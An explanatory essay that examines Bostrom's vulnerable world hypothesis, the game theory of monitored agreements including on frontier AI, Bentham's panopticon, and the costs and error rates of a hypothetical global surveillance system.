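# Total global surveillance as the extreme form of coordination, and the case for targeted agreements instead

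## Coordination, monitoring and the extreme case of watching everyone

A global panopticon is a hypothetical system that continuously watches every person and organisation in the world and can intervene before anyone completes a forbidden act. Writers on catastrophic risk discuss it because some dangers arise when states, companies or individuals would all be safer if everyone held back, but none of them can trust the others to do so. In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), the philosopher Nick Bostrom argued that some inventions could be so destructive and so easy to use that only worldwide real-time surveillance would give civilisation a general defence against them. He left open whether the world should build such a system. The main alternative is targeted coordination, in which states, large companies and other powerful actors agree to restrict and monitor only a short list of dangerous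 activities. Treaties on nuclear arms and ozone-depleting chemicals take this approach, and several recent proposals would extend it to the most advanced artificial intelligence.

### A race between two parties

Suppose two rival powers, A and B, each choose whether to restrain a dangerous programme or race ahead with it. The numbers below show how good each outcome is for each power, with A's number first.

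| | B restrains | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A restrains** | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| **A races** | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

If B restrains, A gets 3 by restraining and 4 by racing. If B races, A gets 0 by restraining and 1 by racing. So A gets one point more by racing, whatever B does. The same is true for B, so both race and get 1 each, when they could have had 3 each by restraining. Game theorists call this a prisoners' dilemma. An unenforced promise to restrain doesn't change the payoffs, because a side that breaks it while the other keeps it still gets 4.

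Suppose the two sign an agreement and set up monitoring that catches a cheat with probability d, and a cheat who is caught incurs a penalty F. If one side complies, the other gets 4 − dF on average by cheating and 3 by complying, so cheating is worse when dF is greater than 1. With a penalty of 2, the monitors need a better than one in two chance of catching a cheat, and with a penalty of 10, they need a better than one in ten chance. A penalty of 1 or less doesn't deter cheating even if the monitors catch every cheat.

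No court fines great powers, so the penalty for breaking an agreement between states is often just the end of the agreement. In *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan 2026), an economist's model of a pause in frontier AI development, a country that its rival catches advancing in secret falls back into the race. In the table above, the cheat would then get 1 instead of 4, a penalty of 3, so the chance of detection must exceed one in three to deter cheating. Gan's own payoffs (3.2 for a successful secret advance, 2.5 for cooperation, 1.0 for the race) give a threshold of about 32 per cent. These payoffs are illustrative and don't measure any real country's interests. The threat must also be believable, which requires the injured country to prefer rejoining the race to sitting still. In Gan's example it does, because sitting still gives it only 0.6, compared with 1.0 for the race.

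The speed of detection matters as well as its probability. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) considers agreements that the parties can verify in near real time. Either side could defect suddenly, but fast detection would let the other respond just as suddenly, so a cheat would have perhaps a matter of hours to turn its head start into a decisive advantage.

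Researchers disagree about whether AI development has the payoffs of a prisoners' dilemma. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) assumes that it does. In its model, each side's security equals its own capability minus some multiple of its rival's, so a side that pauses alone loses ground, and both sides cut safety work towards the bare minimum. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) also counts the harm from a catastrophe. If that harm is large enough, the leading country prefers to pause as long as its rival does too. The threshold is higher when a country would gain more by racing alone or lose more by coming second. Above the threshold, racing alone is worth less than the payoff of 3 from joint restraint, and the remaining problem is to reassure each side that the other will pause. That requires much less monitoring, but a government will only see the payoffs this way if it believes the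 risk of catastrophe is real.

### When monitoring has to be nearly perfect

The inequality treats detection and punishment as interchangeable, so a one-in-ten chance of a $1,000 fine counts the same as a certain fine of $100. People do not quite behave that way. According to *Five Things About Deterrence* (2016), a bulletin from the National Institute of Justice, the research arm of the US Justice Department, even very harsh punishment deters poorly when criminals think they are unlikely to be caught. A government with an intelligence service presumably calculates more carefully than an individual criminal, but relying on very low detection rates still looks risky, even when the penalty is enormous.

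Most agreements can work with a moderate chance of detecting violations. Near-perfect monitoring is necessary only when penalties do not deter, when a single violation is irreversible, or when violations leave few distinctive traces.

Penalties do not deter the "apocalyptic residual", Bostrom's term for the few actors who would destroy civilisation even if they would suffer greatly themselves. For them F is effectively zero, so no value of d raises dF above 1. Bostrom accepts that deterrence would be inadequate here even if the authorities were certain to catch every perpetrator, so the monitors have to stop the act itself.

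Irreversible violations call for a stricter standard than deterrence. At Gan's threshold, a calculating government has no reason to cheat, but one that cheats anyway, perhaps because it has misjudged its chances, succeeds about 68 per cent of the time. Parties to a fishing quota could tolerate that rate, but nobody should accept it for an act that no later response can undo. By Gan's formula for the stricter standard, limiting the chance of success to 5 per cent would take nearly eight times as much monitoring as deterrence alone.

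A programme that fills factories leaves traces in its buildings, purchases and power supply, but a person working at home with common materials may do nothing unusual until the last moment. Monitors cannot tell in advance which part of ordinary life matters, so they have to observe ordinary life in general to have even a modest chance of noticing. Total surveillance has most to offer in the worst case, where a person who cannot be deterred prepares a catastrophic act and gives no warning signs.

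### The range of coordination

Parties can coordinate in many ways short of watching everyone. Voluntary norms are the least demanding. In *The Adolescence of Technology*, a January 2026 essay, Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, suggests that AI companies publicly promise not to stockpile military hardware or turn their products into propaganda. He also wants an international taboo against the worst uses of AI. Anyone who breaks such a norm mainly risks their reputation.

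Declarations go a step further. Each party states what it has or what it will do, and others can compare the statement with what they observe. Inspections let outsiders check in person. Plan A, a proposal by the AI Futures Project that Gan uses as a test case, relies on both. The United States and China would declare their computing power, and inspectors would count chips and audit data centres. Supranational control gives a body above the parties the power to compel them. Bostrom mentions a global institution that would keep its own nuclear weapons as a buffer against any state that tried to rearm. The most extreme form is the global panopticon, in which Bostrom pictures everyone wearing a camera-laden tag around their neck.

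An arrangement becomes more demanding as it covers more actors, covers more of what they do, or lets the monitors act sooner. A global panopticon is the limit case because it sets all three to the maximum. Detection is then close to certain for every act, and the penalty no longer affects the calculation, because someone whom the police stop beforehand never gets the payoff of 4. Nobody needs to know in advance which activities are dangerous, either.

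Real agreements can be extensive in one respect and very limited in another. The Montreal Protocol, which phased out ozone-depleting chemicals, includes nearly every country but covers a single class of substances. Arms inspectors may examine a few sites closely and ignore the rest of the country. An intrusive inspection is therefore not necessarily a step towards watching everyone.

### Bentham's prison, and what machines change

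The word "panopticon" comes from a prison design that the English philosopher Jeremy Bentham described in *Panopticon; or The Inspection-House*, a set of letters he wrote in 1787. His brother's plan was for a circular building with cells around the circumference. Each cell has a window in the outer wall and a light iron grating on the inner side, so daylight shows whoever is inside. Partitions stop the prisoners from seeing one another. The inspector sits in a central lodge behind blinds, and partitions inside the lodge block any stray light that would reveal whether anyone is there. Bentham estimated that a six-storey building 100 feet across would hold 288 people.

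Bentham thought that every prisoner should ideally be watched at every instant. He took that to be impossible, so the next best thing was for each prisoner to have reason to believe he was being watched and no way to check. One inspector cannot watch 288 people at once, but this uncertainty means that all 288 have to behave as though he were watching them. In the terms used earlier, the blinds make prisoners perceive a d well above the real one.

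Bentham thought the appearance of being watched had to be backed by frequent real inspection. Otherwise, he predicted, prisoners would try slight offences, go on to worse ones if those succeeded, and so learn that inspection was loose. He also wanted the inspectors to be watched. The head keeper would be able to see the junior staff as easily as the prisoners, and the public would be free to visit. The British government finally rejected the project in 1813.

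Software removes the shortage of human attention that Bentham designed the panopticon around. Amodei observes that recording every public conversation in the United States would probably not violate the constitution, but that so much material used to be too difficult to sort through. AI could transcribe and interpret it all, then combine it into a picture of the attitudes and loyalties of most citizens. He thinks this could produce a "true panopticon" on a scale that does not exist today, even in China.

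If automated systems can watch everyone constantly, surveillance no longer has to rely on people believing they are watched. The tower in Bentham's prison could affect only people who knew about it, whereas a system built to intercept acts can also work on people who don't know about it or don't care. Such a system also needs far fewer human watchers. Amodei considers this a danger in itself, because governments have so far depended on many people to carry out their orders, and some of those people refuse. There is also no obvious equivalent of the public inspection Bentham planned. He thought a visitor could inspect all of Newgate, London's main prison, in a quarter of an hour if it followed his plan, but no visitor could check billions of automated judgements.

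### Who watches whom, and who decides

Surveillance, verification and transparency all reveal hidden conduct, and people often confuse them. Surveillance gathers information about people or organisations whether or not they have promised anything. Recording a city's street conversations to find out who is disloyal is surveillance, and total surveillance extends this to everyone, all the time. Verification checks a specific commitment. An inspector who counts the chips in a declared data centre to see whether the number matches the agreement learns little about anything else. With transparency, the party that must answer for its conduct lets anyone look, as the keeper of Bentham's panopticon would by admitting the public. The same camera could serve any of these purposes, so the rules about what the viewer may look at and do with the results are a better guide to which one is happening than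 the equipment is.

It also matters whom the monitors watch. Bostrom identifies two weaknesses in the present world order. States cannot reliably stop every individual or small group within their borders from doing something terrible, and no reliable mechanism stops states themselves when vital interests pull them towards conflict. Surveillance of citizens addresses only the first weakness. If both governments in the race above put a camera on each of their own citizens, the payoffs would not change, because the governments are the ones racing.

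More domestic control could make matters worse. Bostrom notes that the bloodiest wars between states drew on the modern state's strength in taxation, conscription and propaganda. He grants that better surveillance might make arms treaties easier to verify, but finds it equally plausible that the net effect would be the opposite. Powerful actors are also the most likely to abuse surveillance equipment. Amodei ranks the Chinese Communist Party first among those he fears might use AI to seize or entrench power, followed by democracies that are competitive in AI, non-democratic countries with large data centres, and AI companies, which he says others should watch carefully.

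A world could in principle solve its large-scale coordination problem completely by becoming a singleton. *What is a Singleton?* (Bostrom, 2005) defines this as a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level, able to prevent threats to its own supremacy and to control major features of its domain. All singletons can solve global coordination problems. The two racers in the table, for example, would no longer decide separately.

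"Agency" has a very broad meaning here. It includes a world dictatorship, a democratic world republic, and a world whose cultures had all adopted the same basic values. It also includes a moral code that spread everywhere because its followers favoured one another and outsiders benefited from joining. A singleton could contain a great variety of people pursuing their own aims, as a liberal democracy does, and it need not interfere much in their lives.

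The definition of a singleton therefore doesn't include surveillance. A singleton based on shared values might need very little, although the moral code would need some, because Bostrom says it can spread only if members can monitor and enforce compliance. He also lists surveillance among the technologies that could help a singleton to form and, later, to last for ever. Heavy surveillance can also exist without a singleton. Amodei describes rival autocratic blocs that each repress their own population but cannot overpower one another, and the race between them could continue. The definition doesn't include tyranny either, but Bostrom sees it as the main risk of a singleton. Unlike a badly run state, a bad singleton would have no neighbours that might overtake it, take in its emigrants or show its people a better example.

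## Bostrom's argument for total surveillance, premise by premise

### The urn and the easy bomb

Bostrom compares invention to drawing balls from an urn, with no way to put them back. Most of the balls so far have been white (beneficial), and some have been grey (mixed or moderately harmful). A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. Humanity has not drawn one yet, which he attributes to luck because people have never been especially careful about what they take out.

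The fear dates back to the first atomic bombs. The *Vulnerable world hypothesis* entry on the EA Forum, a discussion site for the effective altruism movement, cites the philosopher Bertrand Russell's 1945 speech to the House of Lords as an early version. Bostrom's paper added precise definitions and a long thought experiment, "easy nukes", which changes one fact about physics.

A real atomic bomb needs several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, and both are very hard to make. Suppose the physicist Leo Szilard, who thought of the nuclear chain reaction in 1933, had instead found that anyone could cause a nuclear explosion by passing a current through a piece of metal between two sheets of glass. He would want his colleagues to stop publishing, but to persuade them he would have to explain why, which would spread the secret. If the government closed the physics departments,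 the dismissed physicists would try to guess the reason. Scientists abroad would discover the method for themselves.

Once the method was public, governments might confiscate glass, batteries and magnets, but shards of glass would lie about for years and some people would hide what they had. In Bostrom's optimistic version, people abandon the cities and live without electricity, and the authorities execute anyone who keeps forbidden materials. Informers, police raids and constant digital monitoring enforce the rules, but this mass surveillance arrives only after the cities are gone. In the pessimistic version, factions fight nuclear civil wars until nobody is left who can build a bomb.

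### What the hypothesis says

The vulnerable world hypothesis is a conditional claim. If technological development continues, people will at some point gain capabilities that make devastation extremely likely, unless civilisation "sufficiently exits the semi-anarchic default condition". Bostrom gives that condition three features:

- **Limited preventive policing.** States cannot watch and intercept people reliably enough to make it virtually impossible for an individual or small group to break the law, even when more than 99 per cent of the population strongly opposes the act.
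- **Limited global governance.** The world has no reliable way to solve global coordination problems, especially when vital national security interests are at stake.
- **Diverse motives.** Many people and states act largely from self-interest, and a few actors belong to the apocalyptic residual.

"Devastation" means an event at least as bad as the death of 15 per cent of the world's people, or a fall of more than half in world output lasting over a decade. In 2019, 15 per cent of the world's roughly 7.7 billion people was nearly 1.2 billion. As a share of population, that is more than double the combined toll of the First World War, the Spanish flu and the Second World War. The drop in output would also be unprecedented. World output fell by an estimated 15 per cent or less in the Great Depression and mostly recovered within a few years.

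Bostrom deliberately sets the bar below human extinction because he wants to know what would be bad enough to outweigh reasonable objections to drastic measures. He thinks even people who deeply distrust government surveillance would accept much more of it if nothing else could prevent the occasional destruction of whole regions.

Civilisation could survive even if the hypothesis is true. A vulnerability opens when someone discovers the dangerous technology, and it closes if protection becomes affordable or the technology is lost. In between, the world can avoid catastrophe if it changes the default condition enough. Bostrom calls this stabilisation.

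### Four kinds of vulnerability

| Type | How devastation comes about | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | A technology has a hidden danger, and people use it in good faith | "Surprising strangelets": a physics experiment turns the planet into strange matter |
| 1 | Individuals or small groups can easily cause mass destruction | "Easy nukes" |
| 2a | Powerful actors can devastate civilisation and have an incentive to do so | "Safe first strike": whoever launches nuclear weapons first survives |
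| 2b | A great many actors each gain from doing slight damage | "Worse global warming": ordinary emissions heat the planet by 15 or 20°C |

The 1954 American test of a thermonuclear bomb, Castle Bravo, resembles a Type 0 case. Scientists expected a yield of 6 megatons because they assumed that only one of the bomb's two lithium isotopes would contribute to the reaction. Both did, and the yield was 15 megatons. According to the scientist Michael Nielsen (2026), in *Which Future?*, the fallout caused many deaths and seriously exposed more than a thousand people to radiation. Before the first atomic test, in 1945, physicists had also calculated whether a nuclear explosion might ignite the atmosphere, and correctly concluded that it would not. Bostrom points out that if the error had been in that calculation instead, and the atmosphere had been ignitable, life on Earth would have ended that year.

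Even this imagined disaster might be Type 2a rather than Type 0, because rivalry could have driven the scientists to take the risk. Had they known of a 1 per cent chance of igniting the atmosphere, they might still have gone ahead for fear that Germany would get the bomb first. Bostrom suggests that a race to build superintelligent machines could create the same pressure, forcing a leading developer to choose between launching an unsafe system and losing its lead to someone more reckless.

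In the "safe first strike" scenario, a few technical details of the Cold War are different. In reality, by the mid-1960s each superpower could expect to have enough weapons left after an attack to strike back, partly because missile submarines were so hard to find. If submarines had been easy to track and missile launches hard to detect, the side that fired first might have escaped nearly unharmed, and each side would have known that the other realized this too.

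Whether a technology creates a Type 1 vulnerability depends on how easy it is to use and how much harm each use does. Bostrom imagines five semi-skilled people who need a year to build one bulky bomb of a few kilotons. That technology might not qualify, because most cities would probably survive. If the same team could make a pathogen in a year that kills billions from one release, civilisation would probably last only a few years. The terrorist groups Aum Shinrikyo and Al-Qaeda have already tried to obtain both nuclear and biological weapons.

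Type 1 is where total surveillance matters most. The argument for it has four premises:

1. Some future technology may let a few people devastate civilisation.
2. Nobody can reliably halt invention.
3. Nobody can cut the apocalyptic residual to zero.
4. Narrower measures protect against only some of the dangers.

The conclusion is that a general defence requires both extremely effective preventive policing and strong global governance.

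### Premise 1: a few people might be able to do it

People have made hundreds of millions of inventions and none has devastated civilisation, but this record is weaker evidence about the future than it seems. Laplace's rule of succession, a standard formula for this kind of problem, starts by treating every possible rate of disaster as equally likely. After any long run of safe inventions, it gives only about an even chance that the next run of the same length will be safe too. Because inventions arrive faster every decade, the next run will take much less time than the last.

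The formula treats inventions as random draws, but they are not random. In an earlier essay, *Notes on the Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, Nielsen (2023) considers the argument that if some form of water could destabilise all other water on Earth, it would have formed by chance long ago. He replies that even over billions of years, chance has tried only a minute fraction of the possible arrangements of water molecules, whereas someone who understood water deeply could search directly for the dangerous ones. Most dangerous weapons come from searches of that sort, so nature's long stability doesn't rule out such a weapon.

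Nielsen also imagines a planet with a carbon dioxide atmosphere and sand made of magnesium grains, each with a thin inert coating. Its inhabitants would never have seen a fire and would find the idea absurd. Then a chemist makes a little oxygen and a hot spark, the sand catches fire, and the heat breaks down the carbon dioxide, releasing more oxygen. The fire destroys everything in its path, and the main thing that had prevented it was that nobody knew enough chemistry to start it.

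Easy nukes are less absurd than they sound, at least in terms of energy. Nielsen estimates that the energy in a one-kiloton explosion would cost about $50,000 to buy as electricity; the special material is the expensive part of a bomb.

All of this supports nothing stronger than "may". Nielsen's Friendly World Hypothesis, roughly the opposite of Bostrom's view, holds that people are extremely unlikely ever to gain capabilities that make the end of civilisation nearly inevitable, even if the default condition persists. Both hypotheses could be true, because a technology might kill 15 per cent of humanity without ending civilisation. Nobody has a good way to estimate the probability of either.

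A better objection is that danger depends on the available defences. A pathogen that could kill billions today might do little harm in a world with cheap vaccines, excellent masks and clean indoor air. If most black balls have a defence that research could find, faster research might even be safer, since it would shorten the wait between the danger and the defence.

A newly discovered antidote protects people only after it has been deployed. An attacker needs to release a pathogen only once, while the defenders must make a vaccine, distribute it worldwide and keep it up to date. Good defences make a Type 1 vulnerability less likely to appear, but they cannot help once one has appeared, because a Type 1 vulnerability is by definition a danger that existing defences fail to contain. Anyone who grants that such a technology exists has therefore granted that vaccines and masks were not enough,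 so the disagreement is over whether one will ever exist.

### Premise 2: nobody can reliably halt invention

To rule out black balls altogether, people everywhere would have to stop nearly all invention. Bostrom thinks this is unrealistic, and that permanent stagnation would itself count as an existential catastrophe. But he does not object to giving up particular lines of research. For example, he would discourage work on enriching uranium with lasers, because slightly cheaper nuclear power is not worth an easier route to a bomb.

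Even a narrow ban has to hold everywhere. As more people become able to reveal a secret on their own, the chance that at least one of them does so approaches certainty. If 100 scientists know something dangerous and each has an independent 3 per cent chance of publishing it, the chance that it gets out is about 95 per cent. A scientist who publishes it need not be malicious, and may sincerely believe that openness will help people find a defence.

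In *Metatechnological mapping and the Ye Wenjie effect*, the astronomer Milan Ćirković objects that Bostrom treats invention as far too random. A driver whose car breaks down may be bewildered by its tens of thousands of parts, but a good mechanic has a mental map of what each part does and which ones tend to fail. Ćirković wants researchers to draw a similar map of possible technologies, like the "tech trees" in strategy games, so that they can find the black balls and leave them in the urn. He considers this more sensible than waiting for a threat to appear and then policing everyone who might use it.

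A rough map of dangerous technologies would be useful, and Bostrom himself modifies the urn so that the balls have textures that hint at their colour. His proposal of differential technological development, which means slowing dangerous technologies relative to protective ones, requires some such foresight. But a map good enough to replace policing runs into Szilard's problem, because anyone who identifies a dangerous technology also tells other people where to look. Nielsen observes that early warnings about the dangers of AI seem to have inspired some of the people who then founded the leading AI companies.

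Ćirković puts the burden of proof on those who say the map is impossible. He notes that Orville Wright did not believe any aeroplane would fly from New York to Paris, and that the mathematician John von Neumann thought in 1949 that computers had reached their limits. These examples count as much against him as for him, because if the people who knew most about aeroplanes and computers could not foresee developments in their own fields, the mapmakers will probably miss some black balls too.

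### Premise 3: some people would still use it

Bostrom thinks it plausible that more than one person in a million belongs to the residual of people who cannot be deterred. In 2019 that would have meant at least 7,700 people. Their motives might include ideological hatred, revenge, extortion, mental illness, or curiosity about what would happen.

There are good reasons to doubt the number. People can already commit mass murder in many ways, but very few try. Those who try may be incompetent, and the police may stop more of them than the public hears about. Some violent groups want something a government could give them, so negotiation might work. The danger comes only from people who have the motive, knowledge and materials at once.

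The residual may well be smaller for these reasons, but in the worst cases it would have to be zero. For a technology that lets an ordinary person kill at least a million people, Bostrom suggests treating it as roughly equally likely that one user could kill a million, ten million, a hundred million, a billion, or everyone. Reaching the 15 per cent threshold would take about 1,160 successful attackers in the first case, 116 in the second, 12 in the third, two in the fourth and one in the fifth.

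If a tenth of the 7,700 people succeed, there are 770 attackers, which is enough in four of the five cases. Halving the residual leaves 385, which is still enough in the same four. A tenfold cut, to 77 attackers, rules out only one more case. Smoothing out the steps between the cases gives a result close to Bostrom's own estimate that halving the residual would lower Type 1 risk by only 5 or 10 per cent.

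Changing people's motives could do more when only a few people can use the technology. A new biological technique may need specialised equipment for its first few years, and laboratories could screen staff with access to it during that time. With Type 2a vulnerabilities, the relevant actors may be only two or three governments. The "safe first strike" scenario would be much less alarming if the two sides felt about each other as Finland and Sweden do.

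Ćirković also argues that totalitarian rule creates some members of the residual. He calls this the Ye Wenjie effect, after a character in Liu Cixin's novel *The Three-Body Problem*. Ye is an astrophysicist who sees Red Guards beat her father to death during China's Cultural Revolution, comes to despise humanity, and invites aliens to invade the Earth. Ćirković warns that if surveillance becomes oppressive, it could produce more people like her, and governments might then respond with still more surveillance.

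The mechanism is believable, but a novel is not evidence of how often it happens. Ye's main collaborator in the same book is an American billionaire who turned against humanity because of radical environmentalism, not because of a totalitarian state. By the arithmetic above, doubling the residual does little to raise the risk in a world without a panopticon, just as halving it does little to lower the risk. Doubling it matters more once a panopticon is running, because the police then have twice as many plotters to catch. Ćirković doesn't reject Bostrom's framework, and he accepts that something like a panopticon might turn out to be necessary.

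### Premise 4: narrower measures leave gaps

Bostrom considers several measures short of total surveillance. Governments could suppress dangerous information, but others may rediscover it. They could restrict materials, which works for plutonium but not for something as common as glass. They could threaten punishment, but this would not deter the "apocalyptic residual", the people who would cause mass destruction even at great cost to themselves. More caution and better risk assessment might prevent an accidental (Type 0) catastrophe, unless a less cautious group came along later, but they would not stop someone who intends to kill.

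In biology he takes partial measures seriously. Governments could, for instance, limit DNA synthesis to a small number of closely monitored companies instead of letting anyone buy a machine that makes DNA. They could also run background checks on the staff of some laboratories and require amateur biologists to have a licence.

The natural objection is that several measures can be combined. If controls on information, controls on materials and ordinary police work each stopped 90 per cent of the attempts that reached them, and failed independently, only one attempt in a thousand would get past all three. If all 7,700 people in the residual tried once, about eight would succeed. Destroying eight cities would be an unprecedented horror, but would fall far short of the threshold for devastation. If each of the eight instead had a pathogen that could kill billions, the three barriers would not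 prevent devastation.

So the premise is true, but the word "general" limits the conclusion. Bostrom shows only that layers of narrow measures would not be enough for every dangerous technology people might invent, and they may still be enough for the ones people actually invent.

### Why both halves of the conclusion

Suppose one malicious person could start a pandemic that kills billions. Preventive policing in nearly every country would not be enough, because the attacker could work in a country without it. Bostrom writes that it would be unacceptable for even a single state to lack the machinery for continuous surveillance of its citizens, or an equally reliable alternative. In this respect, a state that refused because its constitution protects privacy would be like a failed state that shelters pirates. The danger from individuals therefore also calls for global governance to compel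 reluctant states.

Other vulnerabilities require only one of the two. In "safe first strike", nuclear-armed states need a power above them that can enforce disarmament. "Worse global warming" also requires governance, but ordinary policing is enough because emissions build up slowly, officials can fine polluters afterwards, and it does not matter if a few escape.

The two together would still not cover every vulnerability. In a Type 0 disaster, by definition, even well-coordinated people would go ahead because they believe that the benefits outweigh the risks, so a world government with perfect surveillance could approve the fatal experiment. Bostrom claims only that the combination would stabilise most vulnerabilities. In a footnote, he allows that either part might make matters worse, for instance if leaders with so much power became more prone to foolish decisions.

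### The High-tech Panopticon and its price

Bostrom illustrates extreme preventive policing with a system he calls the High-tech Panopticon. Everyone wears a "freedom tag" around the neck, fitted with microphones and cameras that point in several directions. The tag continuously sends encrypted video and sound to remote computers, where AI programs classify the wearer's activities, hand movements and nearby objects. If something looks suspicious, the feed goes to a "patriot monitoring station", where a "freedom officer" watches and listens.

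The officer can speak to the wearer and ask for an explanation or a better view, or send an inspector, a police unit or a drone. People may take the tag off only in places that have enough other sensors, which include most buildings and vehicles. Software blurs intimate body parts, and it can hide faces and names until an investigation needs them. Other software and human supervisors monitor the officers. Encryption would not protect a plotter, because the cameras would show what he typed and what appeared on his screen.

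Bostrom chose the Orwellian names deliberately. He says "freedom tag" is meant as a reminder of the full range of ways people could use such a system. In the variants he mentions, glasses could replace the necklace, or only people on a long list of suspects might have to wear a tag. In another, the software sends an anonymous clip to 100 randomly chosen citizens, and the authorities receive the original if at least ten of them think it deserves investigation.

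Bostrom says that if the cost of monitoring one person fell to around $140 a year, everyone in the world could be monitored continuously for less than 1 per cent of world output. For 7.7 billion people, that would cost $1.08 trillion a year. World output in 2019 was roughly $88 trillion at market exchange rates and roughly $135 trillion at purchasing-power parity, which adjusts for lower prices in poorer countries.

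| Measure of 2019 world output | Share at $140 a person | Price at which the share is exactly 1 per cent |
|---|---|---|
| Market exchange rates, about $88 trillion | 1.2 per cent | $114 |
| Purchasing-power parity, about $135 trillion | 0.8 per cent | $175 |

The claim therefore holds at purchasing-power parity and narrowly fails at market exchange rates. Market rates are better for estimating the cost of cameras and chips, which countries buy on world markets, while purchasing-power rates are better for the wages of local officers. The total is around 1 per cent either way, and the difference would hardly affect whether the world should build the system.

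The $140 is a much bigger uncertainty, because it is a hypothetical future price. It comes to about 1.6 cents per person per hour, which has to cover the tag, the transmission and storage of the video, the computing, and the wages of every officer and inspector. In a country that produces $700 a head, $140 is a fifth of output, so richer countries would have to pay for much of the world. Bostrom suggests that at this price the system might save money overall by nearly eliminating many crimes, but he gives no figures for the savings.

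Bostrom sees two ways total surveillance could become politically possible. People might gradually accept one convenient form of monitoring after another, or a few disasters might frighten governments into a crash programme. He expects that after the loss of several major cities, the public would support locking up a hundred innocent people for every real plotter, and surveillance tags might then seem like the gentler choice.

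### Building it early and leaving it off

Bostrom thinks it would be too late to start building the surveillance system after disasters had created the political will for it. The tags, networks and monitoring stations would take many years to build and make reliable, not counting the time needed to win political support. The warning might be very short. For example, a leading laboratory might publish a paper, and the following week a blogger might explain how anyone could use the result to kill millions. Governments might then have only days or hours to respond.

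International agreement could take longer still. Both superpowers understood the danger of nuclear war throughout the Cold War, and the world spent well over $10 trillion on nuclear arms, yet decades of effort produced only limited disarmament. So Bostrom considers building the capacity for surveillance and interception in advance but leaving most of it unused. The means to police a Type 1 danger would then exist before anyone knew what the danger was.

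Bostrom admits that a system on standby would be dangerous too. He quotes the writer Julian Sanchez, who imagines compulsory cameras in every home that the police switch on only with a warrant. The police might respect the law for many years, but the cameras would be hard to remove, and a later government could abuse them. Bostrom calls this "turnkey totalitarianism". The risk of permanent tyranny could outweigh the protection and needs to be weighed separately.

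Technical safeguards might lower that risk. Bostrom suggests designing the system so that several independent parties must consent before it runs and each official sees only the information they legitimately need. He also argues that a careful project in calm times could reduce the risk of tyranny by preventing a reckless one in a crisis. That is possible, but it assumes that a crisis government would keep the careful system's safeguards. Such a government would have strong reasons to remove them, and most of the equipment would already be in place.

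Standby also depends on someone noticing the danger in time to switch the system on, a problem that doesn't arise in the story of the blogger. If a plotter finds a dangerous method and tells nobody, the first warning may be the attack itself. With easy nukes, the world might lose a city, then start the system and prevent further attacks. If the weapon were a pathogen that can kill billions from one release, starting the system after the attack would be too late. Standby therefore works best against dangers that are visible in advance or involve many separate attacks. To stop a single catastrophic attack planned in secret, the panopticon would have to run all the time, so the option of leaving it off loses most of its appeal.

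### What Bostrom leaves open

In the policy implications listed after his paper's abstract, Bostrom writes that civilisation "would need" ubiquitous real-time surveillance to have a general capacity to deal with inventions that enable individuals to cause mass destruction. This describes what a general defence would require. Many readers have taken it as a recommendation, but he never says that the world should have such a defence regardless of the downsides. He calls the truth of the hypothesis an open question, though he thinks it would be unreasonable to be confident that it is false.

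Bostrom concludes that the hypothesis gives a "pro tanto" reason for stronger surveillance and global governance, meaning one that counts in favour but may be outweighed by other reasons. He says almost nothing about the drawbacks, explaining that they are already well known, and warns readers not to infer that he thinks they are weak. He offers no overall verdict. He also grants, as the previous section described, that stronger domestic surveillance could make conflict between states worse, so even the benefits are mixed.

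The reason is also narrower than a general case for powerful government. It supports the ability to stop acts that nearly everyone strongly opposes, and to settle international disputes where failure would be devastating. It does not support watching people for petty crime or political opinions. But it also gives no reason to prefer a legitimate government. Bostrom notes that, as far as the hypothesis is concerned, a single superpower strong enough to impose order on everyone else in an emergency would be sufficient.

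In practice, Bostrom would start small, with better tracking of dangerous biological materials, tighter checks on biotechnology suppliers' customers and a stronger biological weapons convention. He adds that these measures cover only some scenarios and may work only temporarily.

Bostrom says that the strength of the reason is roughly proportional to the probability that the hypothesis is true. For surveillance, that is too generous, since the dangers that make the hypothesis true could be ones that watching individuals would not prevent. The relevant probability is that of the hypothesis, multiplied by the share of it that comes from dangers only total surveillance could stop, and by the chance that the system works. As an illustration, values of 30 per cent, a third and a half give a 5 per cent chance of saving civilisation. That would still be worth a great deal, but it depends heavily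 on the last factor, whether the system could pick out the few people who matter.

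## Whether total surveillance could detect the rare dangerous act

A system that watches everyone can fail by missing a plotter or by flagging someone innocent. According to Bostrom, whether an attack can be intercepted depends on how long it takes to carry out, how visible the preparations are, and whether the police can tell them apart from behaviour nobody wants to ban. He thinks a state making full use of existing technology could plausibly stop a considerable share of Type 1 dangers. He doesn't say how low the error rates would have to be, but we can estimate them roughly with simple arithmetic.

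### False alarms among eight billion people

If one person in a million is a plotter, in line with Bostrom's guess about the apocalyptic residual, a world of 8 billion people has 8,000 plotters. Suppose the system flags 99 per cent of them and wrongly flags only 0.1 per cent of everyone else.

| | Flagged | Not flagged |
|---|---|---|
| **Plotters** | 7,920 | 80 |
| **Innocent people** | about 8 million | about 7.99 billion |

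Only about one in a thousand people flagged is a plotter. The detector wrongly flags just 0.1 per cent of innocent people, but there are a million innocent people for every plotter, so it flags about a thousand of them for each plotter. Catching the 80 plotters it misses would barely change the ratio. If plotters were ten times rarer, only about one in ten thousand people flagged would be a plotter.

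The public in Bostrom's scenario would tolerate a hundred innocent prisoners for every real plotter. With 7,920 plotters caught, that allows 792,000 mistaken arrests, so the false-alarm rate has to be about 0.01 per cent, a tenth of the rate assumed above. Each prisoner would then have about a 1 per cent chance of being a plotter, a figure Bostrom mentions as a possible threshold for locking people up in advance.

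These rates assume that each person is screened once, but a panopticon would screen people continuously. If the 0.1 per cent false-alarm rate applied to each day separately, there would be 8 million false alarms a day. If errors were independent, about 31 per cent of innocent people, or 2.4 billion, would set off at least one alarm within a year. To keep that yearly share at 0.01 per cent, the system could wrongly flag a given person on only one day in about 3.7 million.

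In practice, false alarms would fall repeatedly on the same people, such as chemists, farmers and crime novelists. These errors would therefore affect fewer people than independent errors would, but affect each person more often.

### When a single miss is fatal

A frightened public might tolerate false alarms. Misses are a harder problem if one successful attack is enough to end civilisation. Suppose each of the 8,000 plotters makes one attempt, the system misses each attempt with probability m, and the misses are independent. Civilisation then survives with probability (1 − m)^8,000. If m is 1 per cent, about 80 attempts get through and the chance of survival is effectively zero. A 99 per cent chance of survival requires the system to miss no more than about one attempt in 800,000.

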